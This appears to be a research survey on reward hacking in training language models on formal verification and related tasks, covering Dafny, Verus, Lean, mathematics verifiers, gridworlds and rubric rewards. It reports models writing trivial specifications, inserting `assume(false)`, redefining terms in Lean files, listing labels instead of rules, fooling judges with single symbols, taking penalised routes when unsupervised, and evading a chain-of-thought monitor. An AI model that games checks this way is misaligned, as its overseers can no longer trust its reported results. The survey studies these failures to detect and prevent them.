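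Verification alone is a poor reward for this task. The researchers fix the program and the model writes the specification, and a specification that allows more behaviours is easier to verify. The model can pass with `ensures true`, or with `requires false`, a precondition that no input meets. A detailed specification usually also needs loop invariants, and a single clause that Dafny can't prove fails the whole attempt. The model therefore faces the same choice between a trivial strategy and a serious one as in the constructed example above.

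### Training on verification alone

Yan and colleagues measured what this reward does to a model. They collected about 20,000 Dafny programs, most translated automatically from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reference specification for each program, and Dafny verified it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples to teach them Dafny's syntax, used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, and kept 512 for testing. The models wrote their answers without reasoning first.

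They compared three reward schemes. The verification reward gives credit for code that compiles and for code that Dafny verifies. The subset reward adds credit when the specification is at least as strong as the reference. The third scheme is the subset reward plus a KL penalty with β = 0.01 and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs.

With the verification reward alone, the verification rate rose steeply, while the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling. The models left out clauses that Dafny could not prove and added trivial ones. One specification for a game board included `ensures -1.111 == -1.111` and `ensures 500 <= 5000`. Another program searches an n-by-n grid for a princess, marked "p". Its reference specification guarantees that the returned position is inside the grid and contains a "p". The specification written by the model trained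 on verification guarantees only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than n.

For each model, the table gives the percentage of outputs that Dafny verified, then the percentage that were at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After training with the verification reward | After training with the subset reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
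| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

At every model size, the model trained on verification alone still wrote strong specifications slightly more often than the fine-tuned model it started from. The fall during training therefore presumably came after an early rise.

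The larger change was in the number of weak specifications that passed. If every strong specification also verified, as the researchers' ranking of outputs implies, weak but verified specifications rose from 21% to 55% of the 3B model's outputs, and from 16% to 72% of the 0.5B model's. At every model size, slightly more than half of the verified specifications were strong before reinforcement learning, compared with between 22% and 40% afterwards. Dafny's acceptance of a specification was therefore weaker evidence that the specification was strong after training than before.

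This result lies between the two extremes of the constructed example. If training had kept the original mix of weak and strong specifications among passing ones, about 47% of the 3B model's outputs would have been strong, but 31% were. If training had selected only between strategies, strong specifications might have nearly disappeared.

### Rewarding strength relative to a reference

The subset reward requires Dafny to prove two implications, where "ref" marks the reference specification and "gen" the generated one:

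$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Rightarrow(\mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{gen}}\Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first formula holds only if the generated specification accepts every input the reference accepts, so it excludes `requires false` unless the reference also accepts no inputs. The second holds only if the generated specification guarantees at least as much as the reference on those inputs, so it excludes `ensures true` unless the reference guarantees nothing. `ensures false` would satisfy the second formula, and neither formula refers to the program, so the ordinary verification step still has to exclude guarantees that the program does not keep.

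Compared with the verification reward, the subset reward raised the share of strong specifications by 9 to 19 percentage points. It lowered the verification rate by 27 points for the 0.5B model, by 10 to 14 points for the three middle sizes and by 7 points for the 14B model. Yan and colleagues call this drop a slight sacrifice, a description that fits the 14B model better than the 0.5B model. But the lost passes were mostly weak specifications. In the 3B model, weak verified specifications fell from 55% to 30% of outputs, while strong ones rose from 31% to 45%.

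Together, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus lowered both rates at every size, although they helped the model find strong specifications when it had many attempts. The researchers tried these additions only with the subset reward, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty would slow the weakening under the verification reward. The entropy bonus also caused the model to keep writing after the program was complete in about 80% of outputs, compared with about 1% before reinforcement learning.

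Some of what the models learned was new. For about 8% of test programs, at least one of the reward-trained model's 128 attempts contained a postcondition that ruled out behaviours that the fine-tuned model's 128 attempts combined still allowed. The models also improved on 300 harder programs, each combining several functions, where the 14B model's share of strong specifications rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

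Trivial specifications became rare. In a sample of 115 failures by the 3B model trained with the subset reward, the researchers classified 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial.

But some of these failures may be due to flaws in the reference. In one example, a program reads a weather record, and the reference requires every value in it, including humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The model's specification required humidity and pressure to be non-negative, which makes more sense. It fails the first implication because the reference allows a humidity of −5 and the model's precondition does not.

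It is also easy to misjudge a specification's strength by reading it. The researchers call one specification for the princess program, written by a model trained with the subset reward, strictly stronger than the reference because it also covers grids without a princess. But as printed, it would allow the answer (−1, 3) on a grid that does contain a princess, and the reference rules that answer out.

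### Rewarding the rejection of impossible behaviour

A comparison with a reference also stops guiding the model once the model matches the reference. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with `findItem`, a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference requires only that such an item exists if the method reports "found", so a method that always reported "not found" would satisfy it. Under the subset reward, a model could add a guarantee about the first item in the list and receive full credit, so it would have no incentive to cover the rest.

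Their method, SpecRL, replaces the reference with negative tests, which are pairs of inputs and outputs that the program cannot produce:

1. A language model suggests inputs, including edge cases such as an empty array.
2. The software runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. The language model suggests wrong outputs that a careless specification might allow. The programs are deterministic, so the program can never produce the altered pair.
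4. The software turns the candidate specification into an executable test of Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) and counts how many of the altered pairs make it false.

The completeness score is the fraction of pairs rejected. By default, the researchers ask for five inputs per program and three wrong outputs per input. After they remove duplicates and failures, about 12 usable tests per program remain. Building 58,256 tests cost about $250.

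For `Max`, the example tests pair the array [3,1,4,1,5] with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and the empty array with 99. The weak specification from the first section rejects only the answer 3, so it scores 1/4. A stronger one also requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of the array's elements, and it drops the precondition. It scores 3/4, missing only the test on the empty array, for which the program returns −1.

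The full reward adds 0.05 if the software can extract code from the output, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if Dafny verifies it, and 0.50 times the completeness score. Without further rules, a trivial specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to any output with a vacuous clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. They also give zero if the model inserts an `assume` statement or changes the program. A filter for particular clauses could miss disguised ones such as `ensures |rpn| == 0 ==> true`, which the models of Yan and colleagues produced. A specification made up of such clauses would still earn 0.50, but it would earn nothing more from the negative tests.

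### Results and ablations for SpecRL

Huang and colleagues started from the fine-tuned models of Yan and colleagues at four sizes, from 0.5B to 7B. They trained one copy of each with SpecRL and another with a reward based on comparison with the reference. They tested both on DafnyComp-Spec, a set of 232 long programs not used for training.

The paper's main reported gains for the 7B model, about 50% in verification and 26% in completeness, are relative increases over the fine-tuned model. With eight attempts per program, the fine-tuned model produced a verified specification for 26 of the 232 programs (11.2%), compared with 33 with the reference-based reward and 39 (16.8%) with SpecRL. Completeness was 21.4% for the fine-tuned model, 20.0% with the reference-based reward and 27.0% with SpecRL. On a second set of 107 programs, with one attempt each, SpecRL raised the verification rate from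 22.4% to 26.4% and completeness from 13.8% to 16.5%.

SpecRL made specifications stronger without making verification less successful. The researchers attribute this to how Dafny handles method calls. When one method has a stronger specification, Dafny can prove more about the methods that call it. Programs in DafnyComp-Spec contain 5.7 methods on average, so this matters more there than in single-method programs.

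The completeness score evidently counts specifications that Dafny did not verify, which is a drawback. With one attempt per program, the 7B model scored 24.3% on completeness, although Dafny verified only 10.4% of its outputs. If the score is an average over all outputs, more than half of it must come from unverified specifications. Some of these may be true but hard to prove, and others may reject wrong outputs only because they require something the program does not do.

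An ablation with the 1.5B model shows this second problem. When the researchers removed the verification reward and kept the negative tests, completeness rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the verification rate fell below the fine-tuned model's 1.7% because the model learned to guarantee too much. Yan and colleagues also removed the verification reward from one variant, but its verification rate fell only modestly and stayed above the fine-tuned model's, possibly because their reward checked strength by proof rather than on a finite set of examples.

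Removing the negative tests instead gave a completeness of 19.1%, lower than full SpecRL but above the fine-tuned model's 17.8%. This run is the closest to a replication of the verification-only result, and it agrees with the table above. In both, training on verification alone gave weaker specifications than training on a reward that includes strength, but no weaker than those the model wrote before the training. If this run still gave zero reward for vacuous clauses, that rule would have blocked the easiest exploit.

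### Strength relative to the code

Within each project, the runs started from the same models and training programs but used different rewards. This is good evidence that the reward caused the differences in strength. The size of those differences is less certain, because each measure of strength has its own errors. A language model wrote the references, and a finite set of negative tests can miss gaps. The tests also require clauses that a computer can execute, and Huang and colleagues could build them for only 4,663 of 15,906 verified programs in their largest dataset. It helps that the two measures agree about SpecRL. Its reward never used the reference, but SpecRL also raised the 7B model's share of specifications at least as strong as the reference from 2.9% to 5.9% with one attempt per program.

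Neither measure depends on what the programmer wanted. If the program has a bug, a specification must describe the buggy behavior to get a perfect completeness score.

Yan and colleagues gave their trained model a faulty method that should return the absolute value of x but always returns x. The model wrote a specification requiring a non-negative result, and Dafny rejected the program. That rejection would help a programmer because it exposes the bug, but during training the same output would have earned no verification reward. Negative tests would make the problem worse. The faulty method returns −3 for the input −3, so a test could label the correct answer, 3, as impossible.

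The model did the same for a faulty method that should return the larger of two numbers. So training on correct programs had not stopped it from writing down the intended behaviour in such simple cases. The researchers tested only the trained model, on six small programs, so they could not tell whether training made this more or less common.

### Verus, hardware assertions and loop invariants

The closest parallel outside Dafny is *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), which had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. The model's weights did not change, but accepted translations became examples in later prompts. When the researchers removed their filters in a test on 100 programs, the model produced one translation with `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes Verus accept anything. Reusing accepted translations as examples was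 enough to spread the statement until the model used it everywhere. After the researchers blocked it, the model turned to trivial specifications and to rarer debugging features, including one that permits infinite loops.

One of their filters tests a specification without a reference. A model tries to satisfy the specification with a very simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts that program, the software discards the specification. The filter catches specifications that don't constrain the length of an output array, for example. It can also catch a weakness that the original program shares, so it complements negative tests built from that program's behaviour.

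In the Verus experiments of Wilf and colleagues, one model proposes specifications and another learns to solve them, so the second model cannot make its own task easier by weakening the specification. It can still exploit a specification that is already weak, as a model did in Tan's Dafny runs, where the specification was part of the task.

Hardware engineers write assertions, which are formal statements about how a circuit's signals behave over time. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to translate English descriptions into such assertions. They first compared possible rewards on 50 correct assertions and on altered versions. A reward that checked each assertion only against the circuit gave the same average score to correct assertions and to versions with the two sides of an implication swapped. For example, "every request gets an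 acknowledgement" could score the same as "every acknowledgement follows a request". A reward that checked whether each assertion implied a reference assertion, and vice versa, distinguished the correct versions from the swapped ones.

The higher reward did not produce better results on a strict test. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote an assertion equivalent to the reference in 20 of 67 test tasks (29.9%). None of the eight GRPO configurations beat this. In one of them, all four samples earned full reward in 18 of 100 training batches, but the test score fell to 26.9%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model may have adapted to the artificial signal names in its training problems. Results were better under a commercial checker that covers more kinds of assertion, where the best GRPO run raised the score from 70.9% to 74.7% on the full set of 79 tasks.

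These runs show no clear move towards weaker assertions. In one configuration the strict score fell by three points, and a looser score that also accepts implication in only one direction fell by 4.5 points. If the model had been replacing exact matches with weaker assertions, the looser score should have stayed about the same. The reward gave a weaker assertion at most 0.6 of the credit for an exact match.

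Research on loop invariants usually avoids the problem by fixing a goal in advance. The invariant `true` holds for every loop but does not help to prove anything. *Quokka* (2025) therefore checks both that an invariant is valid and that it helps to prove a given assertion about the program. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) likewise uses a training prompt for invariants that help to prove a stated property. In an example from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model's invariants were all correct, but the proof of the assertion failed because they gave only a lower bound for the loop counter j and left out the upper bound, j ≤ m + 1.

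Researchers applied reinforcement learning to this task before today's language models existed. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes Code2Inv, which trained a neural network through interaction with a solver and solved 92 of 133 benchmark problems. When the assertion is fixed, an invariant too weak to prove it fails the test, so a model earns no reward for writing one. But the invariant only has to be strong enough to prove that assertion, and it may leave out other facts about the loop that a later proof would need.

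## Experiments that compare the reward with a second, withheld check

Yan and colleagues rewarded models for passing Dafny and measured the strength of the specifications as a separate check that did not affect the reward. Other researchers have applied this design to different tasks and plotted both scores as training continued.

Let r be 1 if an output passes the rewarded check and 0 if it fails, and let h be the same for the withheld check. The gap between the average scores is

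$$E[r]-E[h]=P(r=1,h=0)-P(r=0,h=1)$$

If every output that passes the withheld check also passes the rewarded one, the gap between the two pass rates is the share of outputs that earn reward but fail the withheld check. Otherwise, outputs that pass only the withheld check can offset those that pass only the rewarded one, and the gap may be small even when there is a lot of exploitation.

The gap also includes ordinary mistakes that the rewarded check misses, so it is often above zero before training. Growth in the gap during training is better evidence of exploitation. A second run that rewards the stricter check can show whether the choice of reward caused that growth. The withheld score also matters on its own. Gupta and Joshi call it a plateau when this score stalls while the reward rises, and divergence when it falls.

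### Rules that name the examples

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. The examples are descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. A program accepts the rule if it picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. This is extensional verification, meaning that the program checks only which trains the rule picks out, not how.

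In their smallest example, `train0` has a red car and is eastbound, and `train1` has a blue car and is westbound. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

A list of the labels also passes:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The program works correctly in both cases. The specification is weak because it requires only the right labels on the given trains, and the list would be useless for any other train.

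The withheld check, isomorphic verification, gives every train and car a new name, keeps their colours and other attributes, and runs the same rule again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called `train0` any more. The check is a program, so nobody has to judge whether a rule looks genuine.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model, for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the verifier that supplied the reward, which had a maximum of 10. In the run with the extensional reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the isomorphic reward, the gap stayed near zero.

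This is direct evidence that a weak specification can cause exploitation even when the checker is an exact program, although it comes from a single pair of runs on one kind of task. The model stopped getting better at finding rules but did not get worse.

Isomorphic verification would miss a list that describes each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars, because those descriptions still hold after the renaming. The near-zero gap in the second run therefore rules out lists of names but not lists of descriptions. A test on new trains would detect both kinds of list.

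Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks in four difficulty tiers. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the extensional check but failed the isomorphic one. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
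| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models that they class as trained without it, including the last three in the table, produced any. But the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3 were trained with RLVR and also produced none, and for OpenAI's models they had to presume the training method. The most informative comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but with a longer reinforcement learning stage. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 with the longer training, which is a small increase but in the expected direction.

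Shortcuts were most common on tasks where the real rule was hardest to find. Across all models, about 460 of the roughly 500 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, about 96% of the GPT-5 nano answers that passed the extensional check were shortcuts. This fits the constructed example in the theory section, where the trivial strategy does better because serious attempts usually fail.

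GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it used more reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use the extra computation to exploit the verifier. However, its share of real solutions on the hardest tasks also rose, from 8% to 44%.

Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like rules. One defined a train as eastbound if it had `car0_1` or any other car on a list, which identifies individual trains by their cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training also rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted for a rule and wrote its list in that form.

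### Lean statements that compile but mean something else

A program can recognise correct answers to Helff's tasks fairly well. Autoformalization is harder to check because no program can decide whether a Lean statement means the same as an English sentence. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models on this task with the Lean compiler as the reward.

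The model received a theorem in ordinary language and wrote a Lean version, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It earned the task reward if the statement compiled, so `theorem foo : True := trivial` would earn it for any theorem. For the withheld check, a judge model compared the two versions and rejected the Lean statement if it dropped a condition, changed a quantifier, or made the claim weaker or stronger. To pass this check, an output had to compile and satisfy the judge. The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of outputs that compiled but that the judge rejected.

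The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 1,000 theorems for 1,000 steps. These are averages over the last 100 steps of two runs per reward:

| Reward | Compiled and judged faithful | Compiled and judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 13.6% | 85.1% |
| Compiler and judge | 34.1% | 7.2% |

Nearly 99% of the first model's translations passed the compiler, compared with 41% of the second's, but the first model produced fewer than half as many faithful translations.

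In a repetition with another model, Gemma-4-12B, training on the compiler reward raised the share of statements that compiled from 22% in the first 20 batches to 94% in the last 20, averaged over three runs. The share that was also faithful fell from 16.5% to 10.4%. This divergence is a worse outcome than in the Dafny experiments, where models trained on verification alone still wrote strong specifications slightly more often than before.

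About 75% of Gemma's compiling statements were faithful at the start, but this proportion fell to 11% with training. If training had raised the probability of every compiling output by the same factor, the proportion would have stayed the same, and about 70% of all outputs would have ended up faithful. Training evidently favoured a general strategy of writing statements that compile easily, as in the "training picks strategies" column of the constructed example. Faithful statements were hard for Gemma to write, since only about a quarter of its outputs compiled even when the reward included the judge.

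The judge counts ordinary mistranslations as unfaithful, as well as exploits. At the start, about one in four of Gemma's compiling statements were mistranslations. If that rate had held, mistranslations would account for about 24 of the 83 percentage points of unfaithful output at the end.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether another language model, acting as a monitor, could detect the problem by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The monitor saw the reasoning but not the Lean statement. In the compiler-only runs with Qwen, its accuracy ended at 16%. It would have scored about 15% by calling every output genuine, so reading the reasoning barely helped it detect the problem. When the researchers added a reward for satisfying the monitor, unfaithful statements rose to 98.4% of outputs and faithful ones fell to 0.6%.

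Adding a reward for reasoning from which the model's own output can be predicted worked better. With it, the unfaithful share was 25.8% and the faithful share was 23.3%. This reward requires no judge, but it left a much larger gap than rewarding faithfulness directly.

### Exact and learned answer checkers in mathematics

For mathematics problems with a known answer, a rule-based verifier extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. It's much simpler than a proof assistant, but it's relevant here because it also reaches its verdict without a learned model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared such verifiers with learned ones.

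The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. One run used the rules alone. In others, a small language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. For the withheld check, the researchers sampled answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to judge whether they matched the reference answers.

One of the small verifiers was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. The verifier still failed as a source of reward. After about 450 iterations, the training reward surged while the score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The model in training had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{"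 or with long meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

Reward from the rules alone stayed close to GPT-4o's score throughout. Reward from two of the other combinations also stayed close, one with the same small model before fine-tuning and one with xVerify-3B, a learned verifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. With xVerify-3B, the gap never exceeded 0.004. The untuned model's result was probably luck, because that model accepted about 24% of answers made of empty symbols when the researchers tested it on them directly.

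Huang, Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets. The fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's score at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and after about 200 steps on general science questions. The model trained on the science questions with this verifier scored 35.9% on a test of graduate-level questions, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% for a model trained using the rules alone.

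Gupta and Joshi survey newer work that found similar results when the judge was a learned model. In one project, 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. In another, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

The rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. Adding the untuned model's verdicts to the rules raised the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain, from 51.8 to 54.5, in a project that corrected a rule-based checker's wrong rejections. These errors leave correct answers unrewarded, but a model cannot earn reward from them.

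All this supports the case for exact checkers, but Helff's extensional verifier was also exact, and a model exploited it within 250 steps. The mathematics verifier's specification was also hard to satisfy with a shortcut, because the model had to produce the reference answer without seeing it, whereas the prompts in Helff's tasks contained the labels that the rule had to reproduce.

GPT-4o also checked only the final answer, so the close agreement in the rule-based run shows that the model was not earning reward for wrong answers, but does not show whether its reasoning was valid.

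Training on a weak specification does not always make a model write fewer correct programs. Gupta and Joshi describe a project in which incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs during training. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on a held-out test changed by only 0.20.

### Observed and hidden reward in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small board games that researchers built in 2017 to study badly chosen rewards. The model receives the board as text and chooses a move. A program, rather than a judge, computes an observed reward for training and a hidden reward that measures how well the model did what the designers wanted.

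In the game Boat Race, the agent earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles, and the designers want it to complete laps. It can also earn points by stepping on and off the same tile, and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did this after training with GRPO. Their observed reward was about 22 and their hidden reward was close to 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both measures.

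So the exploit was a poor strategy even for maximizing the observed reward. The models found it immediately, GRPO reinforced it, and they never sampled a full lap, which could have earned more reward. Better exploration might have fixed this without changing the reward, though an entropy bonus did not stop the behaviour.

In the second game, Absent Supervisor, the two rewards conflict. A short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the observed reward applies the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take this route during training, and a longer record of past moves, credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent it. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10.

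Reinforcement learning opened a gap that was not there before, as Çağatan and Zhao stress, but all the models started near the lowest possible scores on both measures. The hidden reward also rose in these runs, though by less, so the models became better at what the designers wanted, which the gap alone does not show.

The prompts never stated the aim of a game, so during training the observed reward was the only description of the task. In a separate test without training, Çağatan and Zhao told a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Some of what looks like exploitation in these games may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an unclear task.

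A hidden reward can be exact and still mislead about how a model would behave elsewhere. In a game about accepting shutdown, an untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect hidden score. Its reasoning showed it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose. The program measured the outcome correctly, but the score was no evidence that the model would accept shutdown in other circumstances.

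### A better verifier or a fuller specification

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of a poor verifier from those of an incomplete specification. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that served as the specification. A verifier model, in place of a formal checker, decided which criteria an answer met.

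A panel of three frontier models provided the withheld check. For each version of the model, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the verifier that all three panel models rejected. With a weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The same panel then compared answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. When the judges used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges rated them less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

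Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Even a faultless verifier would not prevent the part of the decline that comes from what the specification omits.

### When the withheld judge is a language model

The withheld checks in the train tasks and the gridworlds are programs, whose limits are fairly easy to see. The others are language models, which can make the same kinds of mistake as the learned verifiers that failed as rewards. Such mistakes bias the measured amount of exploitation, downward when the judge accepts bad outputs and upward when it rejects good ones.

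GPT-4o is the best validated of these judges. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two people on 1,000 answers and found almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Those answers came from ordinary models, not from the runs that collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases fool GPT-4o about 15% of the time, compared with 81% for Llama-3-70B. But such mistakes would have raised the collapsed run's score, so they cannot explain why the score GPT-4o gave it fell.

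The Lean judge has a harder task, and even people get it wrong, as errors in published formal statements show. Some algebra limits how much its mistakes could matter. Among statements that compile, let t be the share that is really faithful, a the judge's rate of accepting unfaithful statements and b its rate of rejecting faithful ones. The judge then reports a faithful share of

$$m=a(1-t)+(1-b)t=a+(1-a-b)\,t$$

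If the judge's error rates a and b stay constant, any change in the measured rate m equals the change in the true rate t multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is at most 1. For Gemma, m fell from about 75% to 11%, so t fell by at least as much if the judge does better than chance. If t had not changed, the judge could have produced this fall only by starting to reject most of the faithful statements during training.

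The figures for the runs that rewarded the judge's verdict are less reliable. In those runs the judge was no longer withheld, so the model could learn to exploit its mistakes. The judge rated 34.1% of statements as faithful, which may overstate the true share.

These comparisons also assume that the judge's error rates stay constant during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If a judge misses more wrong answers as the trained model improves, the measured gap between the reward and the withheld check will be too small late in training, when exploitation is most likely.

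Mahmoud and colleagues reduce this risk by using judges from three companies and counting a criterion as wrongly credited only when all three reject it. Each judge agrees with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another. Still, the three judges provide less information than three independent opinions would. In one project that Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine frontier models overlapped so much that the models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

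The panel's preference for the original model is harder to assess because another measure conflicts with it. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving throughout training. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards answers for containing something, so it may share the training rubrics' weakness. A blind comparison by physicians, without rubrics, would help settle which measure is right.

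Researchers can detect some errors without a judge. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests answer checkers on rewritten answers that are correct by construction, so any rejection is a mistake. Isomorphic verification similarly changes a task in a way that should not affect the verdict, then checks whether the verdict changes. Researchers could apply this idea to Lean by rewording a theorem without changing its meaning and having the model translate both versions into Lean. Lean could then check a proof that the two translations are equivalent. A model that translated every theorem as `True` would pass this test, so researchers would also need to test whether the translations are faithful.

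## Reports of exploitation from training runs

In the experiments above, researchers added a second check because they expected the reward to have gaps. Developers who train a large prover usually trust their checker and find a fault only if something looks odd. Three accounts give enough detail to trace a case from the original reward to what remained after the repair. They cover a large Lean prover from the Chinese company Meituan, two Lean provers from DeepSeek, and the Dafny models in Tan's thesis.

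### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the file around the theorem

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward only if Lean compiled the whole file without errors or missing proofs and the theorem in the file matched the theorem in the problem. The model could change anything else in the file, since a long proof often needs its own helper lemmas and definitions.

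Around step 80, the share of training proofs that passed rose sharply. The team found that many of the new successes were fake. The model had left the theorem unchanged but altered the text around it so that the theorem became easy to prove or bypassed Lean's normal checks.

The team lists nine patterns, which fall into three broad types:

- Some patterns change what the theorem means. A file can redefine a term that the theorem uses, so that the same words state something trivial.
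- Others add assumptions that the problem does not contain. If an added assumption is false, Lean can derive anything from it.
- The rest interfere with the checking itself, for example by making Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, or by using features that relax its safety rules.

The team illustrates the patterns with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition about a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S, and the task is to prove that S contains every positive integer. One illustration redefines divisibility so that every number divides every other. The conclusion then follows in a few lines, although the theorem's wording is unchanged.

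These are checker flaws as the first section defines them, because the files passed without proving the original theorem. The fault was in the software surrounding Lean's kernel. That software compared only the theorem with the original problem, and nothing in the account points to an error in the kernel itself. The team traced the weakness to existing open-source evaluation tools, so other projects using those tools may have had the same flaw.

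To fix the exploit, the team wrote a parser that converts the problem and the submitted file into syntax trees and looks for forbidden differences anywhere in the file. The team added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. It then collected proofs of 1,024 training problems from both the exploiting model and the repaired one, and applied the checks one after another.

| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
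|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The theorem also matches the problem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The rest of the file also passes the new check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model satisfied the original reward on 999 problems, but 713 of those proofs failed the new check. Only four of the files that compiled had a mismatched theorem. Nearly all the exploitation was in the part of the file that the reward ignored, as expected if training discourages the tricks that a check catches and reinforces the others.

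The two models share their first 80 training steps and differ only in their reward for the next 16 to 20, so this comparison is close to a controlled experiment. The repaired model produced 499 acceptable proofs and the exploiting model produced 286. The exploiting model may still have been able to prove theorems as well as before, because a trick that nearly always works will displace real attempts that might fail. It is also unclear whether its real proofs became rarer after step 80 or only stopped becoming more common, because there is no count of acceptable proofs at that step.

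Exploitation on this scale leaves the model little to learn from. The team used a variant of GRPO. If each proof passes independently with a probability of 97.6%, about 82% of groups of eight proofs contain no failures, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

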